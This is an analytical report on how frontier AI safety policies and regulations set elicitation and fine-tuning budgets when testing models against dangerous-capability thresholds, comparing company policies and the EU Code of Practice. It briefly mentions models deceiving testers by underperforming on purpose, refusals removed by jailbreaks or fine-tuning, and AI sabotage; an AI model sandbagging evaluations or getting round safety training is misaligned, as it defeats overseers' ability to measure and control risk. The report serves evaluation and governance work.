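# Elicitation spending and fine-tuning in the definition of dangerous capability thresholds

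## What a capability threshold measures and how spending changes the result

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer ties its safeguards to what its models can do. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The policy covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks with little human help. A capability threshold describes a level of one of these abilities at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

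Whether a model reaches a capability threshold depends partly on how much testers spend. The same model may fail a task with a few cents' worth of computation and solve it with a few thousand dollars' worth. It may also fail as released but succeed after further training on similar tasks. Every threshold therefore depends on an assumed level of spending, stated or not.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025, nine of which contain capability thresholds.

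### The if-then form

Under a capability threshold, if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the tripwire capability is advising a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and it must store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy or even keep the model.

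Capability thresholds are appealing partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree to require safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. People who expect such models soon will get safeguards soon if they are right, and people who expect them late or never give up little beyond the cost of testing.

Some policies have since loosened the "then" part of the commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy included a pledge to pause if the company could not protect a model in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments. These policies still need an "if", because a developer that weighs risks case by case still has to find out what its model can do.

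Developers could have attached the "if" to training compute or risk instead of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared these options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Training compute, the amount of computation used to make the model, is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation, while some large models have only benign abilities. The Forum would use it as an initial filter at most. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct approach, but AI lacks aviation's accident records and well-understood ways of failing. Capability thresholds became the usual choice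 as a compromise, because they are closer to harm than training compute and easier to measure than risk.

The drawback of this compromise, which the Forum describes in general terms, is that a capability threshold alone can miss the context in which people will use a system. Cost is part of that context. A proper estimate of risk would include the attacker's budget, since the chance of harm depends on how many people can afford to cause it. A description of a capability alone leaves the budget out, so someone has to add it.

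### How a test stands in for the dangerous act

No one is allowed to run the experiment that a weapons threshold describes, but the Carnegie Endowment's paper sets it out as an ideal. Evaluators would give determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment, the model, and moderate amounts of time and money, and tell them to make and release the weapon. They would then check whether these people succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform a control group that has everything except the model. This ideal already includes a budget, the "moderate amounts of time and money", but evaluators tend to overlook it as they replace the ideal with tests they can run.

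The closest substitute is laboratory work that resembles the hardest steps but uses a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people. Another substitute is to have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, to learn which steps most need help. The cheapest substitute, and the most common in 2024, is a set of questions about biology or chemistry. The Forum's technical report on industry practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes a similar range. Developers may compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already judge safe, test for a single skill that experts consider a bottleneck, or simulate long stretches of an attack with and without the model.

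The cheap tests use tasks that are strictly easier than the dangerous act, so any model capable of the act would also pass the test. Failing therefore shows that a model is below the threshold, but passing doesn't show that it is above, so the developer then has to test harder or treat the threshold as crossed. Many policies also require action at a "buffer" some way short of the capability itself.

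This inference has a weak joint. It needs the failure to come from the model, and a model can also fail because the evaluators prompted it badly, gave it the wrong tools or cut it off too soon. Testing with too little effort, or under-elicitation, breaks the argument exactly where a developer relies on it most, when it declares a model safe enough to release without extra protection. (Even a perfect test would leave a further gap: *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments measure what models can do and not the risk they pose, and that there is little guidance on getting from one to the other.)

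### What elicitation consists of

Elicitation means getting a model's best possible performance on a task. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects the capabilities likely to be accessible "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR's reason for not testing a model exactly as it comes is that thieves, customers and the developer's own staff will all be able to improve it.

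Prompting is the lightest form of elicitation and includes clearer instructions, worked examples, and requests to reason step by step. It takes hours of skilled work but hardly any computation. The next form adds tools and a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it memory and a loop in which to act. METR's minimum is that the model can reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

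The inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use on one task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A larger budget lets the model reason for longer, try things, read error messages and start over, but only if the scaffold lets the model use it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had models summarise their earlier work whenever the running text grew too long, so that an attempt could continue past the context window. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well beyond the budgets that published evaluations normally allow.

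The same tokens can also be used for repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 2% of the time reaches about 87% in a hundred tries. The formula overstates the chance of success in practice, because a model often repeats the same mistake and someone has to recognise the successful try. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests twice, once telling the model whether each submission was correct and once only acknowledging the submission. The difference also matters for threat models, because an attacker probing a server learns quickly whether an exploit worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks for a less certain answer.

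Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks, changes the model itself. It can teach the model a new skill, or just teach it to follow instructions and use its tools properly, which METR treats as the minimum an evaluator should do. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines every question about pathogens scores zero on a pathogen test regardless of what it knows. The Forum's report therefore lists maintaining "low-refusal" versions solely for assessment as a good practice, on the grounds that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or basic fine-tuning.

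No evaluator can try everything, so METR's guidelines include a procedure for judging the failures that remain. Spurious failures include refusals, bugs, a token limit that stopped the run early, and an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. Evaluators should fix these or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, still count as failures if honest efforts to train them away have not worked. METR places trade-offs between these two categories. These are cases where a fix for one kind of task hurts performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task. The procedure lets evaluators credit a model with abilities that moderate extra effort would reach, without having to make that effort. METR described it as informed guesswork and had not tested whether the categories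 behave as expected.

By METR's count, seven of the twelve policies state an intention to evaluate models without understating what they can do: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Magic and xAI have capability thresholds but make no such statement. The count covers only intentions, and the seven companies word theirs differently enough to imply quite different elicitation budgets.

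### Capability as a function of spending

Let C(b, a) be the best performance a model can reach on a task when someone may spend up to b on running it and up to a on adapting it beforehand. Performance can be a success rate between 0 and 1. The inference budget b covers everything the model uses on the task, including repeated attempts. The adaptation spending a covers changes to the model or its scaffold for that kind of task, mainly fine-tuning, and includes the removal of refusals and the engineers' hours. An attacker pays a once and b for each target, so n targets cost a + nb. Heavy adaptation therefore makes more sense for someone with many targets than for someone with one.

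Because C is the best performance achievable within the allowance, and nobody has to spend all of it, C never falls as a or b grows. A particular set-up can still do worse with longer runs, as happened in studies that McFadyen and colleagues cite. Any measurement is a lower bound on C, since evaluators try only a handful of the methods that the same money could buy. Plotting performance against b with a held fixed gives a capability curve, which McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report instead of a single score. In their view, the high-spending end of the curve helps show what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low-spending end helps show how accessible the capability is to everyone else.

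Now let T be the level of performance that the threshold describes. There are two ways to decide whether a model has crossed it.

- Any-cost rule: the threshold counts as crossed if the highest value of C(b, a), over all b and all a, is at least T.
- Realistic-cost rule: the threshold counts as crossed if C(b*, a*) is at least T, where b* and a* are stated amounts that the relevant actor would pay.

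Suppose the threshold is breaking into a certain class of hardened server half the time, with b* at $1,000 per server and a* at $10,000. A hypothetical model succeeds 8% of the time at those amounts, and 55% of the time when its users spend $2 million on fine-tuning and then $200,000 per server. It has crossed the threshold under the any-cost rule but not under the realistic-cost rule.

Because C never falls as b and a increase, a model that crosses the threshold under the realistic-cost rule also crosses it under the any-cost rule. The rules disagree only when the threshold lies between a model's C(b*, a*) and its maximum, and raising b* and a* shrinks that gap. How strict the realistic-cost rule is depends on the values chosen for b* and a*. The any-cost rule doesn't require choosing these values, but nobody can observe a maximum over all budgets. Evaluators have to stop somewhere, and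 if the curve is still rising when they stop, they have underestimated what the model can do.

Existing terminology blurs the any-cost and realistic-cost rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* defines a "maximal capability evaluation" as one that uses all available tools to look for the maximum attainable limit of a harmful capability, which sounds like the any-cost rule. But the same definition calls for a specific threat model, such as someone who steals the weights but lacks significant computation or data for fine-tuning, and warns against assuming "an adversary of unlimited resources". These conditions make it the realistic-cost rule with a* set low.

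### Whose spending counts

Much of the confusion about capability thresholds comes from using "elicitation effort" for three amounts: what the evaluators spent, what an attacker could spend, and what the threshold specifies. These amounts can differ, and each mismatch has a different consequence.

Evaluators who spend less than the threshold specifies can conclude little from a low score, so they have to extrapolate or leave a margin. A companion report from METR (2024) recommends a margin even after a careful evaluation, to cover improvements made by the developer before the next round of tests and by outsiders, particularly with stolen weights.

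Evaluators who spend more than the threshold specifies have an easier problem, at least for inference. They can log how many tokens each success took in one long run and use that to find the performance at b*. This may understate C slightly, because a model told that its budget was small might have used a quicker strategy. With fine-tuning, evaluators can't work out from a model trained for $2 million what $10,000 of training would have achieved, so they need a separate training run.

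The worst mismatch occurs when an attacker can spend more than the threshold specifies, because the policy can then fail to address the danger even if every test is sound. The mismatch can also arise after the test, as computation gets cheaper and users find better prompts and scaffolds, often within months of a release. For this reason, the Forum's report suggests treating assessment results as valid for a limited time.

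Developers know about the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these frameworks, quotes one framework's warning that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the developer puts into assessing risk. The graders gave that framework 50% on this criterion because it didn't justify that its own tests matched what threat actors would do. To justify that, a developer must first specify the actor, which depends on the threshold. For a weapons threshold, the actor may be a novice with a subscription or a state programme with stolen weights. For a threshold on automated AI research, it is usually the developer itself, which has the weights, the engineers and more computation than almost any attacker.

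## What company safety policies say about elicitation effort

Few companies give a figure for the inference budget b* or the adaptation budget a* that their thresholds assume. Most either describe an attacker and leave evaluators to work out what that attacker could spend, or list techniques to try. Prices appear mainly in thresholds about automated AI research, where a company can compare the cost of running its model with its own payroll.

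Anthropic's policy has the longest history, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The company first defined elicitation effort as a percentage of training cost, later defined it by describing a realistic attacker, and then dropped its general clause on elicitation.

### A limit of 1% of training cost

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe or showed early signs of replicating itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks. Either capability counted if the model had it immediately or could gain it "with additional post-training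 techniques corresponding to less than 1%" of its total training cost.

The 1% figure is part of the definition of a dangerous model, not a limit on what Anthropic's testers could spend. In the notation introduced earlier, it sets a* at 1% of training cost. A model that became dangerous only after tuning that cost 3% as much as its training would have stayed at ASL-2, even if Anthropic knew about the danger.

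That makes it a realistic-cost rule for adaptation, but it oddly ties the cost to what the model cost to train. For a model that cost $50 million to train, a* would be $500,000, and for one that cost $2 billion it would be $20 million. The rule therefore became stricter as training became more expensive, even if attackers had no more money to spend.

Anthropic defined post-training techniques broadly, as the best elicitation methods it knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. But the main text of its 2023 policy set no limit on the cost of running the model afterwards, which can be very high even when a scaffold costs little to build. Read strictly, the policy limited tuning to a realistic cost but allowed inference at any cost. Anthropic may not have considered inference costs, since the reasoning models that made long runs worthwhile arrived about a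 year later.

Anthropic did not consider refusals when setting a model's level, because it wanted the level to reflect the underlying knowledge and abilities and argued that anyone could almost certainly fine-tune refusals away for less than 1% of the training cost. Refusals mattered only later, when Anthropic decided whether it could release an ASL-3 model. World-class experts then had to attack the model with its safety training and misuse detection switched on, probably for many dozens of hours per subject, and fail to get seriously dangerous help.

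Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. It told evaluators to use elicitation techniques close to the company's best, so that they would not underestimate what someone with stolen weights could achieve. If Anthropic found that it had under-elicited a deployed model that could pass the tests, it planned to stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

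### From a percentage to a realistic attacker

Anthropic removed the 1% figure in October 2024, saying that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. It replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Under this requirement, as worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025, the company had to demonstrate that researchers, "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", could not get sufficiently useful results from the model on the relevant tasks.

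The word "extrapolate" meant that researchers could spend less than an attacker would, as long as they spent enough to project the results the attacker would get. They also had to treat jailbreaks and stolen weights as possible, so they had to test versions of the model without safety training that could hide its abilities.

Anthropic's policy committed it to only basic fine-tuning, enough for the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. The policy also said Anthropic would "consider" the gains a realistic attacker could get from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Evaluators therefore had to take into account that an attacker who wanted help with a virus might train the model on virology, but they did not have to try such training themselves.

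Anthropic's overall standard was that a model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic allowed for some later improvement because someone might steal the model in the months after testing, or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning product. It conceded that these later gains were very difficult to estimate.

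Version 2.2 thus applied a realistic-cost rule to both kinds of spending, although it did not mention inference by name and "resources" had to cover it. The amounts depended on the actor:

- For the lower weapons threshold, the actors were people with basic scientific training, "funding" of no stated size and up to a year to spend. Anthropic would compare what they could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023.
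- For the higher weapons threshold, the actor was a moderately resourced state programme. The test was whether a team with the skills of new biology PhDs could approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

The higher threshold fits poorly with the definition of "widely accessible". The state programme in that threshold could presumably build custom infrastructure, so the elicitation standard may have been based on less effort than the programme could make.

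Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Weak elicitation would then lead to stronger safeguards, but only if the company recognised the weakness. Its online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists shortcomings it had already found from its first year under the policy, including evaluations that lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step). Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but started to track such gaps.

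OpenAI took a similar approach in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Its evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could extract from the model. Evaluators therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

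OpenAI's policy ties elicitation effort to the access that outsiders will have, and gives fine-tuning as the example of what evaluators should do if the company plans to release the weights. For a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, a* can be close to zero apart from the removal of refusals. That is reasonable if the weights stay there. Anthropic assumed in its 2025 policy that they might not, so its evaluators had to allow for an attacker who could retrain the model.

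OpenAI's inference rule is also a realistic-cost rule, set towards the high end of what the company expects attackers to do. But a product's most capable setting is a poor estimate of an attacker's budget, because someone who runs the model a thousand times and keeps the best result can spend far more than one run at that setting costs.

Microsoft comes closest to Anthropic's wording in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, which says evaluators should extrapolate from the resources they used to those available to the actors in the threat model. It goes further on fine-tuning by including, in its list of techniques, fine-tuning the model on the capability being tested. Google DeepMind's framework from the same month aims to equip models with scaffolding and other additions so that evaluators assess the systems people are likely to build, which again implies a realistic cost.

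Amazon's 2025 framework sounds more like the any-cost rule, since it calls for "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of a model's dangerous capabilities. But under the Frontier Model Forum's definition of that term, an evaluation can be "maximal" and still assume an attacker of modest means.

METR counts xAI among the companies with no stated aim of full elicitation. One of xAI's 2025 release criteria was that its model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Testers measure how often the model refuses with its safeguards working, and the measurement does not account for longer runs or an attacker's fine-tuning.

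### When a company has to test again

Elicitation methods improve after a test ends, so a policy also needs a rule for when to test again. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods, so a better algorithm increases it even if the hardware stays the same.

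Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, aiming for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that falls just short of triggering the tests may have four times the effective compute by the next test, which would put it at four-sixths of the dangerous level and leave a 1.5-fold margin. This margin holds if capability grows smoothly with effective compute and evaluators elicit equally well each time. A new scaffold that makes the same model far more capable could use up the margin without further training.

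In 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer and lengthened the calendar interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said it could not yet confidently predict how large a buffer should be, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a buffer. Testing every three months had also pushed teams to evaluate models often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic reported finishing one round three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation.

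Under version 2.2, a full assessment was due once a model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on tests in risky domains, or once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic measured the accumulation in calendar time because it had no better metric, so six months counted the same whether or not users had discovered a powerful new technique. The rule also covered existing models, so a model could come due for retesting even if Anthropic had not changed it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment early.

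Other developers began with similar multiples. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 version relies more on events. It calls for evaluating each new frontier model, and existing models after a significant change in how people can use them, such as the opening of fine-tuning or the release of weights. These events change what an attacker can do with a model. A better scaffold published independently by outsiders can do so too, but OpenAI's list of examples doesn't include this case.

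### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July 8, keeps the new structure. It has no general clause on elicitation. It no longer includes the requirement to extrapolate to realistic attackers, the minimum fine-tuning, the testing without safety training, the forecasts of how elicitation would improve, or the fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic also no longer promises to treat a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot show otherwise.

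The remaining commitments are much looser. Anthropic will put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. It will publish Risk Reports that document each covered model's evaluations and their results. The company prefers to require a strong argument for safety because it cannot yet say in much detail, in advance, which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It admits a drawback of this approach, that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

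None of this shows that Anthropic now tests with less effort. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law, includes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. But outsiders can no longer check an evaluation against a standard set beforehand in the Responsible Scaling Policy. They have to judge each Risk Report on its own, after the tests. GovAI thought the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

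Risk Reports also replaced the old retest triggers. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it analyses the risks of any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to analyse that model too. The regular schedule gives Anthropic a chance to notice that better elicitation has made an old model more dangerous, but the policy does not require it to retest the old model.

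Anthropic's policy still covers an attacker's ability to modify a model, but in its security recommendations. For the threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". An attacker's fine-tuning therefore affects whether the safeguards are adequate once a model has crossed the threshold, but the policy no longer has a clause that makes it part of deciding whether the model has crossed. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

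### Prices inside the thresholds

The 2026 policy no longer has the general clause, so any assumptions it makes about spending have to come from its individual thresholds, which vary a good deal.

The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The 2025 version assumed they had funding and up to a year. Version 3.4 specifies neither funding nor a time limit, so it is unclear whether a model meets the threshold if a novice could succeed with it only by spending $100,000 on computation.

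Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to dissemination, that would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes, and says it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for actual threat actors.

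This is a realistic-cost rule, but the millions must also cover laboratories, materials and salaries, and the policy doesn't specify how much is left for running or tuning the model. The footnote still excludes extreme cases. For example, a team with $5 million could not replace the specialist with a model that needs $50 million of inference to do the job.

The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The relevant spending is what the organisation already spends on the system's ordinary work, not an attacker's budget.

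Anthropic states a cost limit only in its threshold for automated research. A model can cross this threshold by being able to do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". Doing a year of their work with the model could therefore cost up to five times what the staff cost per year.

If a staff costs $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $8 billion would not meet the condition, though it would already have crossed the threshold under the any-cost rule. If the price of running the model then fell by 40%, to $4.8 billion, it would meet the condition even though its capabilities had not changed. A developer that uses this clause therefore has to track prices as well as capabilities.

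The factor of 5 makes the threshold more cautious than a simple comparison with wages, because it can apply while the model is still considerably more expensive than people. This gives some warning before replacing them becomes profitable. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether K means the price customers pay or its own computing costs, which could differ several times over. It also doesn't say whether K includes the cost of tuning the model for research. A one-off cost of $2 billion would matter much more if Anthropic charged it to a single year than if it spread the cost over several.

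A limit based on wages can also miss the value of speed, since a company might pay ten times its payroll for researchers who finish a year's work in a month. Anthropic's alternative condition could cover that case, because a model also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. The company must observe or expect the rate of progress to double, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

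Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because Anthropic compares progress multiplicatively. If computation and algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double speed has to bring two such gains in succession, or 81-fold. Anthropic can observe this without assuming a budget, because it sees what its models achieve at the price it is paying. The condition therefore follows the realistic-cost rule automatically. An expectation of future doubling still depends on what the company plans to spend.

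Anthropic has had trouble settling this condition. The 2025 version set the equivalent threshold at about a thousandfold gain in effective compute in one year. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applied both the replacement and acceleration conditions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

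Google DeepMind also included costs in its research thresholds. In 2024, a model had to be able to automate the whole AI research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour to reach the highest level. The February 2025 version instead described a model that could automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at approximately comparable all-inclusive costs. "All-inclusive" suggests that tuning and infrastructure count. On price alone, the 2025 threshold applies earlier than the 2024 one because the model no longer has to be cheaper than people. Anthropic's factor of 5 applies earlier still.

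The same Google DeepMind version used cost differently for cyberattacks. A model reached the threshold if its help could cut the overall cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The overall cost includes what the attacker spends on inference, so a model that could carry out the attack, but only for as much money as hiring a skilled team, would not reach the threshold. This version of the realistic-cost rule has no fixed b*, because the amount an attacker can spend on the model depends on what the attack costs without it.

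OpenAI's 2025 framework also uses a factor of five, but applies it to time. A model can reach the highest level for AI self-improvement by producing a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. It can also reach that level by working as a superhuman research scientist. Neither condition includes a price, so a superhuman researcher that cost a hundred times as much as its human colleagues would still qualify.

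### The policies compared

The table shows the rule each text implies for inference and for tuning. "Open" means the text does not settle the matter.

| Policy | Inference | Tuning | Actor | Cost clause | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Any cost, by omission | Realistic cost, fixed at under 1% of training cost | Mainly non-state attackers, including thieves of the weights | The 1% limit | Fourfold effective compute, and every three months |
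| Anthropic, May 2025 | Realistic cost | Realistic cost; basic fine-tuning as a minimum | From novices with funding and a year to moderately resourced states | None in figures | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of progress in elicitation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Realistic cost for novel weapons and automated research; otherwise open | Open, apart from the limits on total cost | Novices, teams with millions of dollars, and Anthropic itself | Within a factor of 5 of staff costs | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
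| OpenAI, April 2025 | Realistic cost at the high end, with top settings and best scaffolds | Refusals removed; fine-tuning if the weights will be released | The adversary in each threat model | None; a fivefold speed-up for self-improvement | New frontier models and significant changes in access |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Realistic cost | Realistic cost, for systems people are likely to build | Attackers, and Google's own research teams | Costs comparable to a research team; tenfold cheaper cyberattacks | Regular early-warning tests |
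| Microsoft, February 2025 | Realistic cost | Realistic cost, including tuning on the tested capability | Actors in each threat model | None | Screening during and after initial training and before release |

Most company policies use the realistic-cost rule, and the any-cost rule appears mostly where a company has left something out. Two companies can both promise to match "realistic" attackers and still get different results, because they imagine very different attackers. Anthropic's 2025 text and Microsoft's would lead evaluators to consider an attacker who retrains the model. OpenAI's would usually do so only if the company planned to release the weights.

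*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) tested whether companies justify such choices by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One framework scored 50% on matching elicitation to threat actors, which was high by comparison, even though its developer had only recognised the problem and not shown how to solve it.

These grades apply to documents, so a company could earn a high mark with a careful justification and then run careless tests, or test thoroughly but score poorly because it wrote little about its tests. The study also came out two months before Anthropic's rewrite, which removed the clause this criterion would have covered.

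## Laws, codes of practice and triggers based on training

A developer can choose the thresholds in its own policy and rewrite them later. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that limit this freedom, but none specifies an amount for elicitation spending. Whether a model is covered depends mostly on the amount of computation used to train it, which regulators can count without testing the model. The EU goes furthest on testing, with a code of practice that describes how much effort evaluators must put into elicitation.

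### The EU Code's terms on elicitation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models available. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, and a company may show compliance in other ways. But the duties are binding, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

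An appendix to the Code requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by performing badly on purpose. Its examples include adapting the inference budget, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. At a minimum, evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model the same tools as the products it will run in.

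This is a realistic-cost rule in which evaluators have to match whoever can get more out of the model, attackers or ordinary customers. The appendix doesn't use the word "realistic", but the Code's glossary fits this reading, because it defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", which is less than everything possible with unlimited spending. The attacker's budget depends on which actors are "relevant", and each company determines this through the risk scenarios it writes, so b* and a* can still differ between companies, as they do under voluntary policies.

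The demand for state-of-the-art techniques may lead evaluators to use methods that their imagined attacker could not. But it applies more to the quality of the methods than to the amount spent, and an excellent scaffold won't reveal much if the run stops after fifty cents' worth of tokens. The Code partly addresses this by requiring "adequate compute budgets" for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It also gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, but it sets no figure for tokens or money.

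The Code's security section does specify a budget for attackers. Companies must protect their models against, among others, outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That budget is for stealing the weights, and the Code does not apply it to elicitation. The figure would not determine a* or b* anyway, since thieves would still need money to tune and run the model afterwards.

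The Code is more explicit about changes in spending after a test than most company policies are. Companies can set an increase in inference compute as a trigger for lighter tests. If a material increase undermines a company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must update its Model Report, which sets out that case. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. When it decides whether the risks are acceptable, it must also include a safety margin for possible under-elicitation.

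The Model Report also describes how evaluators elicited the model's capabilities and how its scores differed across test settings. The company gives the full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes at most a summary, so the Office can check the elicitation effort much better than the public can.

There is less public evidence of what companies do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with developers' published reports. It notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in some tests on chemical and biological weapons, where a model gets credit if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score about 67% under pass@5 if its attempts were independent. Pass@5 is a real adjustment to the inference budget, but an attacker with an automated set-up could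 easily make more than five attempts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as the framework that California law requires and as the public summary that the EU Code calls for. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, as it does in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The document's risk tiers describe actors such as "small organizations" and novices with a basic technical background, but include no token budget or price. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework separate, partly because that policy does not depend on the compute thresholds in the law.

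### How laws count later training

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but they can decide how much effort to put into elicitation. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

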